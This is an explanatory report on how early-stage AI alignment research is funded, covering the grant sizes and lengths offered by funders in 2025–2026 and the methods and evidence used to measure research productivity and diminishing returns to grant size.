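# Grant size, grant length and the productivity of early-stage alignment research

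## How alignment research is funded and what a grant specifies

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. This definition comes from *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many alignment researchers and fund their work. Outside the companies, grants fund most alignment research, giving a person or an organisation a sum of money to do research for a period. Funders must decide how large each grant should be and how long it should last. Economists have studied both decisions, mostly in biomedical and university science. The evidence for alignment is limited and covers only a short period.

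### Who does the work outside the companies

The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI runs with other governments, companies and charities, backed 60 projects in its first round. UK AISI highlighted three to show the range of recipients. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that weighs how far to trust what it reads. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make the training of AI models more predictable.

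Many others have far less institutional backing. Fellows join a company's or charity's programme for a few months. Independent researchers have no employer and often rely on successive grants. New nonprofits may have only two or three people. Early-stage alignment research is work by people like these, who have no established programme or institution to support them. A Yale professor's project does not count, even if the professor is new to alignment.

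OpenAI and the nonprofit Resolution both see a role for outside researchers in alignment, even though the AI companies have the newest models, the computers and the salaries. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project, OpenAI maintains that companies have the advantage in work that needs frontier models and heavy computing. It sees no such advantage on conceptual and theoretical questions, and it wants somebody to pursue other ideas in case today's dominant methods fail to scale. Researchers at Resolution, which people from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026, think most safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They also think outsiders are freer to say publicly when they find only obstacles.

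Alignment research produces little that can be sold, because results such as theorems about the oversight of AI systems are published openly. Governments pay for some of it, and much of the rest comes from a handful of wealthy donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform where researchers publicly request funding, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety giving at $409 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The next largest figure is $60 million, from Longview Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million. In 2026 Moskovitz also contributed to that fund, covering nearly half of its main round. A nonprofit with grants from several funders can therefore still depend on the same donor for more than one of them.

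### What a grant fixes

A research funder can specify the terms of its funding in advance, but not the output it is paying for. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) quotes the economists Azoulay and Li, who define research grants as "upfront payments for the delivery of incompletely specified and non-contractable R&D output".

Grant size is the total that one recipient receives in one grant. Grant length is the period the money has to cover. Neither figure is very informative without the other, because $150,000 supports one person comfortably for a year but three people only tightly for eight months. Some funders allow a no-cost extension, which gives the recipient more time but no more money, so a grant can last longer than its stated length.

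The word "upfront" in the definition is not always accurate either. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, the Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and pays one instalment in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can easily cover a month or two of costs, but an independent researcher needs another source of money for the first month's rent.

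Grants also restrict how recipients use them, most commonly by limiting overhead, the share of a grant that a university or other host takes for buildings and administration. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a $40 million call for technical safety research, allows overhead of up to 10 per cent of direct costs. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives researchers credits on Tinker, its service for adapting models, and allows no overhead. A university that insists on overhead must waive it, find the money elsewhere or turn the grant down. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) also limit the credits to the approved proposal. Recipients need the company's written approval before they publish anything that uses its materials or refers to it. This probably covers most of what they write about experiments on Tinker, and would include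 unfavourable findings about the service.

Other funders consider where the recipient will work. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 call with typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000, gives strong priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. It considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases.

Renewal terms vary widely. The credits in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program*, worth up to $1,000, expire after a year and can't be extended or renewed. By contrast, Coefficient Giving has just renewed its support for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives that figure and reports that the funder's total commitments to technical safety, security and field-building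 were $351 million in 2025 and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

Some funders promise money on a condition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million, of which $8.83 million is in matching pledges that the fund pays only if the recipient's other donors meet the matching requirements. Small schemes mostly promise no further money, so the recipient applies again to whichever fund is still open. Some funds close, as the Long-Term Future Fund, for years a standard source of small safety grants, did in August 2026. UK AISI announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

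### Stipends, projects, seed money and credits

Funders use the one word "grant" for four rather different things.

A stipend covers one person's living expenses while they work or retrain. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers Career Transition Grants to people moving into full-time safety or biosecurity work. According to Manifund, these generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000. Fellowships add other support to the stipend. According to Granted, a grant-search site, Anthropic's fellows receive a weekly payment plus about $60,000 worth of computing over four months.

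A project grant pays for a piece of work, which may involve several salaries as well as computing and data. It lasts as long as the project is planned to take, so a researcher who finishes on time can lose their job as soon as the work is done.

Seed money pays to start an organisation. EA Funds, which launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 to replace the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that most new organisations begin with small grants and that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs. It says large institutions seldom make grants of that size, and it wants to fill the gap. BlueDot's Seed Grants run from $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months. Timaeus, whose staff helped to found Resolution, began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four donors on Manifund, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). "Seed" now also refers to much larger sums. In Project Tailwind,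 Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders, "pre-seed" means $200,000 to $2 million and "seed" means $2 million to $20 million.

A grant of computing credits pays only for access to models or machines. Credits suit a doctoral student or a professor who already has a salary, but they do little for an independent researcher who needs money to live on. Credits make up the smallest grants. The first 77 grants described in BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* averaged about $650, and most went on computing and credits.

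Some grant money is passed on as smaller grants. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers whom experts have nominated, according to its *Grantmaking* page. Manifund gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who choose recipients on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 such grants worth $5.1 million, averaging roughly $15,000. The same dollar can therefore be counted in both a large grant and a small one, so a list of grants by size overstates how concentrated the money remains.

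### What was on offer in 2025 and 2026

Funders publish the sizes of their grants far more readily than the lengths.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, opened a $40 million funding call in early 2025. Its staff expected to spend the money over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest. Grants were typically between $50,000 and $5 million and could cover anything from quick payments for model access to start-up packages for new academic labs and money for new research institutes. Coefficient Giving gave a length for only one category, single projects, which would typically run for six months to two years.

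The Alignment Project publishes more detail about its grants. Most projects last 6 to 24 months, and the default is a year. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which UK AISI shortlisted 101. Those applicants spent four weeks refining their proposals with a research sponsor from the institute before a panel chose 60. The chosen projects share about £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each, or about $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

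The Transformative AI Fund expects its grants to be typically below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. It has not published a standard grant length. It started with about $1 million, enough for six grants of $150,000 until other donors contribute, whereas its predecessor had made more than 820 grants since 2017.

Resolution's grant is at the upper end of the range. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for regranting, and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and how much computing the organisation needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The founders want one large organisation partly because they expect theorists from different areas to solve one another's problems if they talk daily. A large organisation can also spread the cost of good security, which it may need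 before a company will share its best models. They hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years of launch. The announcement gives no end date for the grant, so outsiders cannot calculate its yearly value. At the same exchange rate, the grant is more than four times the whole first round of the Alignment Project, which Resolution's chief founder, Geoffrey Irving, oversaw as chief scientist at UK AISI.

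Other large grants from the same funder have stated lengths. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

| Scheme or grant | Pays for | Size | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Tinker credits | Up to $50,000 | Credits expire after 12 months | Thinking Machines Lab |
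| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals, new organisations, new projects | Typically under $150,000 | None published | EA Funds |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | New projects and organisations | $20,000–$200,000 | 6–12 months | Manifund |
| Alignment Project | Projects | £50,000–£1 million | 6–24 months, usually 12 | UK AISI |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | Credits, projects, labs, institutes | $50,000–$5 million | 6–24 months for single projects | Coefficient Giving |
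| Redwood Research | An existing nonprofit | Over $70 million | 2 years | Coefficient Giving |
| Resolution | A new nonprofit | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions | None published | Resolution |

Along with the credits in the first row, Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* offers model access, support and regular check-ins for up to six months, half as long as the credits last.

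### How university grants compare

Grants in American university science offer a benchmark for alignment grants. Myers and Tham put the median grant at the 150 universities that receive the most research money at $300,000 over three years. They also plotted the size and length of 222,041 grants from 2000 to 2012, excluding any above $2 million or longer than ten years, to prepare for a survey of professors. The comparison with alignment is rough because the awards are old and the professors who win them usually already have a salary, while a stipend or seed grant may be its recipient's only income.

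Even so, these safety grants are clearly shorter than university grants, and a recipient will be looking for the next one within months of starting. They are not small when measured per year. The median university grant pays roughly $100,000 a year. A BlueDot Seed Grant at the top of its range pays at least twice that rate, and the average Alignment Project award, over the default single year, pays about six times that rate.

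University funders have also left much of the range untried. Myers and Tham found that grants of more than six years were exceptionally rare. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of grants ran for over six years and paid under $1 million, though small, long grants might work as a kind of insurance for researchers. Longer grants tend to be larger, with each extra year associated with about $500,000 more in total. Researchers with long grants therefore usually have more money than those with short ones, and it takes some ingenuity to separate the effects of length and money.

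A funder with a fixed budget has to choose how many people to support, how much to give each of them, and for how long. Coefficient Giving's $40 million would cover 800 grants at the bottom of the range in its call ($50,000) or eight at the top ($5 million). At $100,000 per person per year, it would support 400 people for one year or 133 for three. These figures don't show which option would produce more research.

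## What research productivity means and how it is measured

A funder has to decide what it means by productivity before it can compare 800 small grants with eight large ones. People who write about research funding use the word for at least four things. The first is the amount of output, such as papers or posts per dollar. The second is the quality of the work, which academics usually define as rigour, originality and significance, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). The third is value to the field, meaning how much the work helps other researchers or, in alignment, makes AI systems safer. The fourth is the training of people who go on to do research that the grant did not pay for.

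A grant can raise one of these measures without raising the others. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) followed the winners of 8,715 education research awards that the US National Science Foundation made between 1990 and 2020. The winners published more after their first award, but their papers did not draw more citations on average or appear in more prominent journals, and the estimates for both were often negative. Education grants also pay for teaching materials and partnerships with schools, which none of these measures count. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity that do not move together across science as a whole. Papers per researcher have risen sharply, but breakthroughs have not kept pace.

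### Average and marginal returns

Suppose a researcher would write two papers with $100,000 and three with $200,000. The average return on the larger grant is 1.5 papers per $100,000, but the marginal return on the second $100,000 is one paper. If another applicant would write 1.5 papers with a first $100,000, the two averages are equal, but the funder gets more papers by splitting $200,000 between the two researchers.

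A funder can calculate its average return by dividing output by spending, but the marginal return is harder to estimate because it depends on what the same person would have produced with less money.

A funder can also use extra money to make more grants, which means lowering its funding bar. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the 2009 stimulus law, briefly gave the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute money to do this. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes a 2015 study in which Danthi and colleagues compared 165 grants from below the usual line with 458 from above it. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable citation impact per million dollars, which suggests the marginal application was about as good a buy as the average one. However, the extra grants were also smaller and shorter. If small grants yield more per dollar, weaker projects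 could have matched stronger ones for that reason alone.

### Selection and treatment effects

Large grants tend to go to people who already have strong records. If people with $500,000 grants publish twice as much as people with $50,000 grants, the money may have caused none of the difference. The part of the difference due to who received the grants is a selection effect, and the part due to the money or its terms is a treatment effect. To predict what would happen if it changed its grant size, a funder needs to separate the treatment effect from the selection effect.

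Selection also makes it hard to learn whether a funder picks well, because reviewers score every application but funders usually see results only from the ones they fund. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* therefore warns against testing reviewers' scores on winners alone. MATS (2026), a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors, faced this problem when it checked how well its selection had worked. A timed coding test predicted who got in, but among those admitted it had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. People who got in despite a low score probably had other strengths, so even a useful test could show no correlation among those admitted.

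Researchers have several ways to separate the effect of winning an award from the effect of selection. Gao and colleagues compared award winners with scholars who had not yet won but later would, so everyone compared was good enough to win eventually. This does not remove selection entirely, since people may win in the year their work starts to go well.

A lottery allows a cleaner comparison between funded and unfunded applicants. The Austrian Science Fund uses one in its 1000 Ideas programme, which makes grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. According to Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, an international jury identifies the proposals worth funding, and a partly random draw then decides which of them get money. Winners and losers within that pool differ mostly by chance, so a later difference in their work probably comes from the grant.

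### Regression discontinuity, step by step

Most funders do not award grants by lottery, so regression discontinuity uses the funding bar as a substitute for random assignment. If the bar is 70 out of 100, an application that scores 71 gets a grant and one that scores 69 doesn't. The first is hardly better than the second, and different reviewers might have reversed their order, so which applicant gets the grant is close to luck.

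1. The analyst collects the scores of all applicants, funded and unfunded, and subtracts the bar from each, so that zero marks the bar.
2. The analyst plots the chance of funding against the score. If everyone above the bar gets a grant and nobody below it does, the design is "sharp". If the funder makes some exceptions near the bar, it is "fuzzy".
3. The analyst checks that applicants just above and just below the bar had similar records before the decision. A cluster of scores just over the bar is a warning that reviewers may have nudged their favourites across.
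4. The analyst plots a later outcome, such as papers over the next five years, against the score, fits a separate line on each side of the bar, and measures the gap between the lines where they meet it.
5. In a fuzzy design, the analyst divides that gap by the jump in the chance of funding.

For example, suppose 80 per cent of applicants just above the bar get grants, compared with 20 per cent of those just below it, a difference of 60 percentage points. If the applicants just above the bar go on to write 0.6 more papers on average than those just below it, the estimated effect of a grant is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one extra paper.

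*Early-career setback and future career impact*, a study of scientists who narrowly won or missed a grant, models the chance that an applicant with score s gets funded as g₂(s) + [g₁(s) − g₂(s)]z. Here z is 1 for applicants at or above the bar and 0 for the rest, and g₁ and g₂ give the chances for those two groups. One regression predicts who gets funded from the score and z. A second relates later publications to that prediction instead of the actual decision, which removes the influence of any exceptions the funder made for applicants it particularly liked.

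The method estimates the effect only for applicants near the bar, so it gives a funder little information about its strongest applicants. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of fellowships for young biomedical researchers, points out that the method also fails when funders often skip well-scored applications for others that fit their priorities better. The same study notes that many unsuccessful applicants join a mentor's grant, apply to a foundation or try again. The method therefore compares a grant with the next best option, not with no money.

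The effects of grant size and length are harder to measure than the effect of getting a grant at all, because an ordinary funding bar only separates people with a grant from people without one. To learn whether $200,000 does more than $100,000, an analyst needs a bar that decides who gets the larger sum. Alignment funders also have few applicants near any bar. In the first round of the Alignment Project, the panel chose 60 of 101 shortlisted applicants, leaving only 41 rejected finalists for comparison.

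### Papers, citations and the top few per cent

Paper counts are quick and easy to collect, but they reward people who divide their work into many short papers and penalise anyone who spends three years on one problem. They have also become harder to compare over time. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, or papers posted before peer review. They looked for signs of AI-written text in each abstract and tracked authors before and after the signs first appeared. Authors who adopted AI writing tools went on to post more papers than similar authors: about 36 per cent more in physics, mathematics and computing, 53 per cent more in biology and 60 per cent more in the social sciences.

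The data end in June 2024, so they cover only early models. Authors may also have taken up the tools just when they had more to publish. But a funder that compares 2021 grants with 2025 grants by counting papers will partly be measuring better software. Polished prose has also become a poor guide to quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a better chance of journal or conference publication among papers written without AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers.

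Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper. A paper in a large field gets more citations than an equally good paper in a small one, so analysts usually compare papers from the same field and year. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* points out that citations can also be critical or trivial. Some bad papers are also cited often. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions* (2026) compares 11,788 papers that journals later retracted with others from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before the retraction year, the later-retracted papers drew about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. They fell below the comparison papers only in the year after retraction.

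Many analysts therefore count only papers in the top 10, 5 or 1 per cent by citations for their field and year. This suits a field with heavy-tailed payoffs, where one outstanding paper matters more than ten forgettable ones. The choice of measure can change which researchers look good. *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's count of AI safety articles, found authors from American organisations on 30 per cent of all the articles but on 44 per cent of the most-cited tenth. European authors were on 18 per cent of all the articles and 17 per cent of the most-cited tenth.

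The measure is very noisy for a single recipient. A group that writes ten papers of ordinary quality has about a 35 per cent chance of getting none into the top tenth. The measure also depends on how the analyst defines the field. A paper could easily be among the most cited in alignment but unremarkable within machine learning as a whole.

### Disruption and novelty scores

The disruption index tries to tell work that replaces earlier ideas from work that builds on them. It depends on how later papers cite the paper in question:

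D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

A paper's disruption index is (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ). Nᵢ counts later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ counts those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and Nₖ counts those that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. For example, if 30 later papers cite the paper but not its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite the references but not the paper, its index is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. If all 40 papers citing it had also cited its references, its index would be −0.4, although its citation count would be the same.

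Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested the disruption index on 10.7 million papers, of which 592 had won or contributed to major honours such as the Nobel Prize. They calculated how often a randomly chosen honoured paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The disruption index scored 0.47 on average, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a simple citation count scored 0.95. Three of the seven variants they also tested beat guessing for every honour, but none of the eight indices improved the results by as much as 1 per cent across the honours when combined with citations.

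This test is a little unfair to the index because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a prize-winning paper need not be disruptive, and a prize probably attracts citations of its own. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) reports a survey in which experts named papers they considered disruptive and others that developed existing ideas. The disruptive papers had an average score of 0.21, in the top 1 per cent of all papers, while the others averaged −0.011. The index identified the right paper 83 per cent of the time, although the experts had seen examples of each kind before they answered.

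The two results are compatible because the survey used the index to distinguish between two kinds of notable paper, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that it did not distinguish notable papers from ordinary ones. The index may therefore show whether a result replaced its predecessors, but not whether the result mattered. One reason, according to *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), is that many breakthroughs answer existing questions, and later papers tend to cite them together with the older work. Zhou and colleagues also found that more than 60 per cent of papers had a higher score ten years after publication than after five, which makes the index a poor choice for judging a recent grant.

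A grant's novelty can be scored on the day it is awarded. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (Zhuang and Acuna, 2019) trained a model on the topics in summaries of recent American science grants, then scored each new grant from 0 to 1 by how unusual its mix of topics was. It matched 170,000 grants to 920,000 papers. With other factors held constant, a paper from an entirely novel grant would collect 76 citations instead of 29 at the National Science Foundation, and 56 instead of 40 at the National Institutes of Health. Novel grants produced no more papers than conventional ones. Gao and colleagues, who also scored the text of proposals, found only weak and uneven links between novelty and later results in education research.

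An applicant can raise these scores by using unusual wording, even without an unusual idea. The scores also measure something different from disruption. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found almost no correlation between three kinds of novelty score and the disruption index after adjusting for chance (−0.04 for one of them). A funder that wants "more innovative" research will rank its grants differently depending on which score it uses.

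### What can be counted in alignment

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 project that BlueDot Impact supported with a rapid grant, is the broadest recent count of alignment output. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The share of accepted papers classed as AI safety rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. The project also searched the full texts for organisations and funders. It found Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in the acknowledgements of 120 papers and the Long-Term Future Fund in 10.

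Ten papers is very few for a fund that made more than 820 grants, but the count leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. Small grants also often paid for training or living costs. The project found only nine papers on AI control, the subject of Redwood Research's large grant. Because it gives each paper a single topic, it may have filed some control papers under monitoring or oversight. Even so, a funder that relied on conference papers would conclude that very few people work on control.

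Forum posts appear much sooner than papers, and researchers use them for ideas that are too short or tentative for a conference. Votes on a post quickly show interest, but a clear post on a popular topic will get more votes than a difficult one on a neglected topic. Download counts for code are higher for tools that many people need, and a good testing library can save other researchers months of work while earning few citations. Most research code is never meant for reuse, so zero downloads is not evidence that the research was poor.

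Adoption by AI companies is the measure closest to value, since an alignment method only makes AI safer if the people who build AI use it. But outsiders see little of what companies do. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, Finke tried to work out companies' priorities by using a language model to sort the titles of 59 publications by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 by Google DeepMind. Anthropic's safety share appeared to fall steeply. A reader then pointed out that the count had missed many of the company's safety posts, which appear on a separate site. Another objected that companies publish little of their work on their most advanced language models, so counting publications cannot show how much of that work concerns safety. Finke had already described the result as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to the real question.

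Later jobs are the obvious measure of people trained. *Where do AI safety fellows go* assembles the careers of more than 600 former fellows, but leaves others to work out from the data what share still work in safety after one, two or three years. A job in safety is good evidence that someone stayed in the field, but it does not show that the grant caused them to stay. When MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025, 32 said they had gained better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only move one candidate ahead of another equally good one. The survey was voluntary, and MATS treats its results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

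Expert ratings can cover any kind of output, including a conversation that changed somebody's plans. MATS has collected more of them than most alignment programmes publish, and the results are not very encouraging. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in their ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal* compares those ratings with reviewers' separate scores for fellows' research plans. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlations between the ratings and the plan scores were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The plan scores had almost no correlation with the number of papers fellows later published (0.03, −0.04 and 0.04).

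Those figures may mean that the ratings are mostly noise, in which case none of them is very useful, or that the ratings measure different things, such as how well a fellow carries out research and how much the plan would reduce risk. Most of these comparisons include fewer than 100 people, which is too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a funder should not use one rating as a stand-in for another.

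The time since a grant ended distorts nearly every measure of productivity. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications* records at least one paper from 31 of 33 fellows in a 2024 cohort, but from only 12 of 87 in a later cohort that had finished about six months before the count. The later cohort had less time to publish, so it was not necessarily worse. A fair comparison would count output at the same interval after each grant, say 24 months.

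Independent checks of results would be a better test of rigour than any of these measures, but they hardly exist in alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study in which one person coded ten alignment papers and found independent verification in none of them. Even the most generous statistical estimate from this small sample would put the share of alignment papers with such a check under 28 per cent.

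### Hard cases for any measure

A researcher might spend eight months on a method for detecting deception in AI models and find that it can't work. If three other people would each have spent six months on the same idea, a clear write-up saves the field 18 months of work. Few people will cite it, though, because it gives them nothing to build on. Vingre found many such cases in the evaluation of 1000 Ideas. About a quarter of the award winners said their projects had not reached their original aims, but some of those projects had produced new methods or collaborations, which monitoring systems rarely count. Most winners still reported no trouble publishing.

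The best evidence that a dead end was useful would come from people who read about it and then dropped a plan. A funder could ask them at little cost, but would miss people who saw the write-up and never considered pursuing the idea.

Public measures of productivity miss unpublished results, even those an AI company is using. Some safety work is kept private because publishing it could help somebody misuse a model. EA Funds plans to leave such grants out of the public database of its Transformative AI Fund and include them only in aggregate reports. Large organisations can afford the security that confidential work needs, so they probably do more of it, and outside comparisons of large and small grants based on public output will understate what they produce. A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement could correct part of this bias, but readers would have to trust the reviewer's assessment.

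The productivity of theoretical work that few people can assess is even harder to measure. The 2026 conference count included 27 papers on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. Specialists can check whether a proof is correct, but deciding whether its assumptions fit any real AI system takes judgement, and the people best placed to judge may be the author's friends, rivals or former colleagues. Citations are of little help in the short run. Zhuang and Acuna describe earlier research in which novel papers collected fewer citations than others at first and more in the long term, so a citation-based evaluation two years after the grant would tend to underrate this kind of work.

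There is little evidence that disagreement among experts is a sign of a bold idea. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* describes a 2018 study that found no link between reviewers' disagreement about an application and its later citations.

### How many grants a comparison needs

Even a perfect measure would leave a problem of numbers. Say that 5 per cent of small grants lead to a major result and 8 per cent of large ones do. A funder wants to know how many grants of each kind it must make to detect the difference. By convention it accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level), and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does exist (the power). The usual formula is

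n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.08 − 0.05)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results would vary by chance. The formula gives about 1,050 grants of each kind, or 2,100 in total. The denominator is the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of grants needed.

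| Small grants with a major result | Large grants with a major result | Grants needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | about 8,200 |
| 5% | 8% | about 1,050 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

The Long-Term Future Fund made a little over 820 grants in nine years, worth just under $35 million. If it had randomly assigned 410 recipients to small grants and 410 to large ones, it would have had only about a 42 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 5 and 8 per cent. The observed gap would have had to be about 3.4 percentage points to reach significance, which is more than the true gap of 3, so any significant difference the fund found would have been an overestimate.

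The funder needs even more grants if evaluators make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the major results and wrongly credit 5 per cent of ordinary grants with one, the funder needs about 2,750 grants of each kind instead of 1,050. A careful definition of "major result" can therefore help more than hundreds of extra grants would.

A funder that cares about cost should compare major results per dollar. If a small grant is $50,000 and a large one $200,000, four small grants cost the same as one large grant and produce 0.2 major results on average, compared with 0.08 for the large grant. About 450 grants of each size would be enough to detect a difference this big, but they would cost more than $110 million, over three times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its lifetime.

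All of these figures give every major result equal weight. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. If one success is worth a hundred others, the comparison between large and small grants depends on which group happened to contain it, and even 2,100 grants might be too few to be reliable. Only the biggest public science agencies make many more grants than that, such as the 170,000 that Zhuang and Acuna studied.

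## Grant size and diminishing returns

Few alignment funders make enough grants to compare large ones with small ones. Researchers have instead used the records of public science agencies to study how much more a scientist produces with more money. Most found that output rises more slowly than funding, which favours smaller grants to more people, but they disagree about the size of the effect.

### The scaling model

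Most of these studies use the same simple model:

output = a × F^b

F is the funding one researcher receives, and a is a constant that reflects how productive that researcher is. The elasticity, b, is the percentage by which output rises when funding rises by one per cent. If b is 1, doubling the funding doubles the output. Returns diminish if b is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. The elasticity also equals the marginal return divided by the average return, so at b = 0.33 the last dollar buys about a third as much research as the average dollar.

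Suppose a funder divides a budget B equally among n people who are equally productive. Each receives B/n, and together they produce

n × a × (B/n)^b = n^(1−b) × aB^b

If a grant of size x produces output ax^b, splitting a budget equally among n people produces n^(1−b) times as much as giving it all to one person. At b = 0.33, twelve grants of $100,000 produce 12^0.67, or about 5.3, times as much as one grant of $1.2 million. At b = 0.8 they produce only about 1.6 times as much, and at b = 1.2 they produce about 40 per cent less.

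Differences in productivity between people matter less when b is low. Suppose the single large grant would have gone to the best of the twelve. At b = 0.33, the twelve small grants would still produce more in total if the other eleven people were only 12 per cent as productive as the best one. At b = 0.8, the other eleven would have to be 57 per cent as productive.

To estimate b, analysts take logarithms of both sides of the model, which turns the curve into a straight line with slope b. They then fit that line to data on researchers' funding and output.

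### Two Canadian studies

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 scientists in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who won operating grants from Canada's natural sciences research council in 2002. For each scientist, they counted papers over the next few years, citations to those papers, citations to the most-cited one, and papers in roughly the top 5 per cent of the discipline. They then estimated b, the exponent relating each measure to funding, where a value below 1 means diminishing returns. Of the twelve estimates, one for each measure in each discipline, seven were significantly below 1. For the number of papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.39 in ecology and 0.84 in chemistry. The highest value, 1.14 for citations in chemistry, was not significantly different from 1. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the variation between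 researchers.

Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher with two others who each had half as much money. They calculated that the best paper from the better-funded researcher received 14 per cent fewer citations than the best paper from the pair, and that the pair's output of highly cited papers was 20 per cent larger. Researchers whose grants grew in the following four years did not, on average, publish more than before.

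One part of Fortin and Currie's data weakens the case for small grants. In animal biology, output hardly changed with funding below about C$25,000 a year. Excluding researchers below that level raised b for papers from 0.40 to 0.98. In chemistry, excluding those below about C$16,000 raised it from 0.84 to 1.12. Above these levels, researchers with grants twice as large published roughly twice as many papers. Fortin and Currie warn that they had too few researchers to be sure the thresholds are real.

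In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) used a far larger sample, comparing the grants of 12,720 university researchers in Québec from 1998 to 2012 with their papers from 2000 to 2013. b ranged from 0.079 for highly cited papers in the social sciences to 0.321 for all papers in the natural sciences and engineering. Output rose steeply until a researcher had about C$50,000 a year and more slowly after that. In the natural sciences and engineering, it began to fall at about C$300,000.

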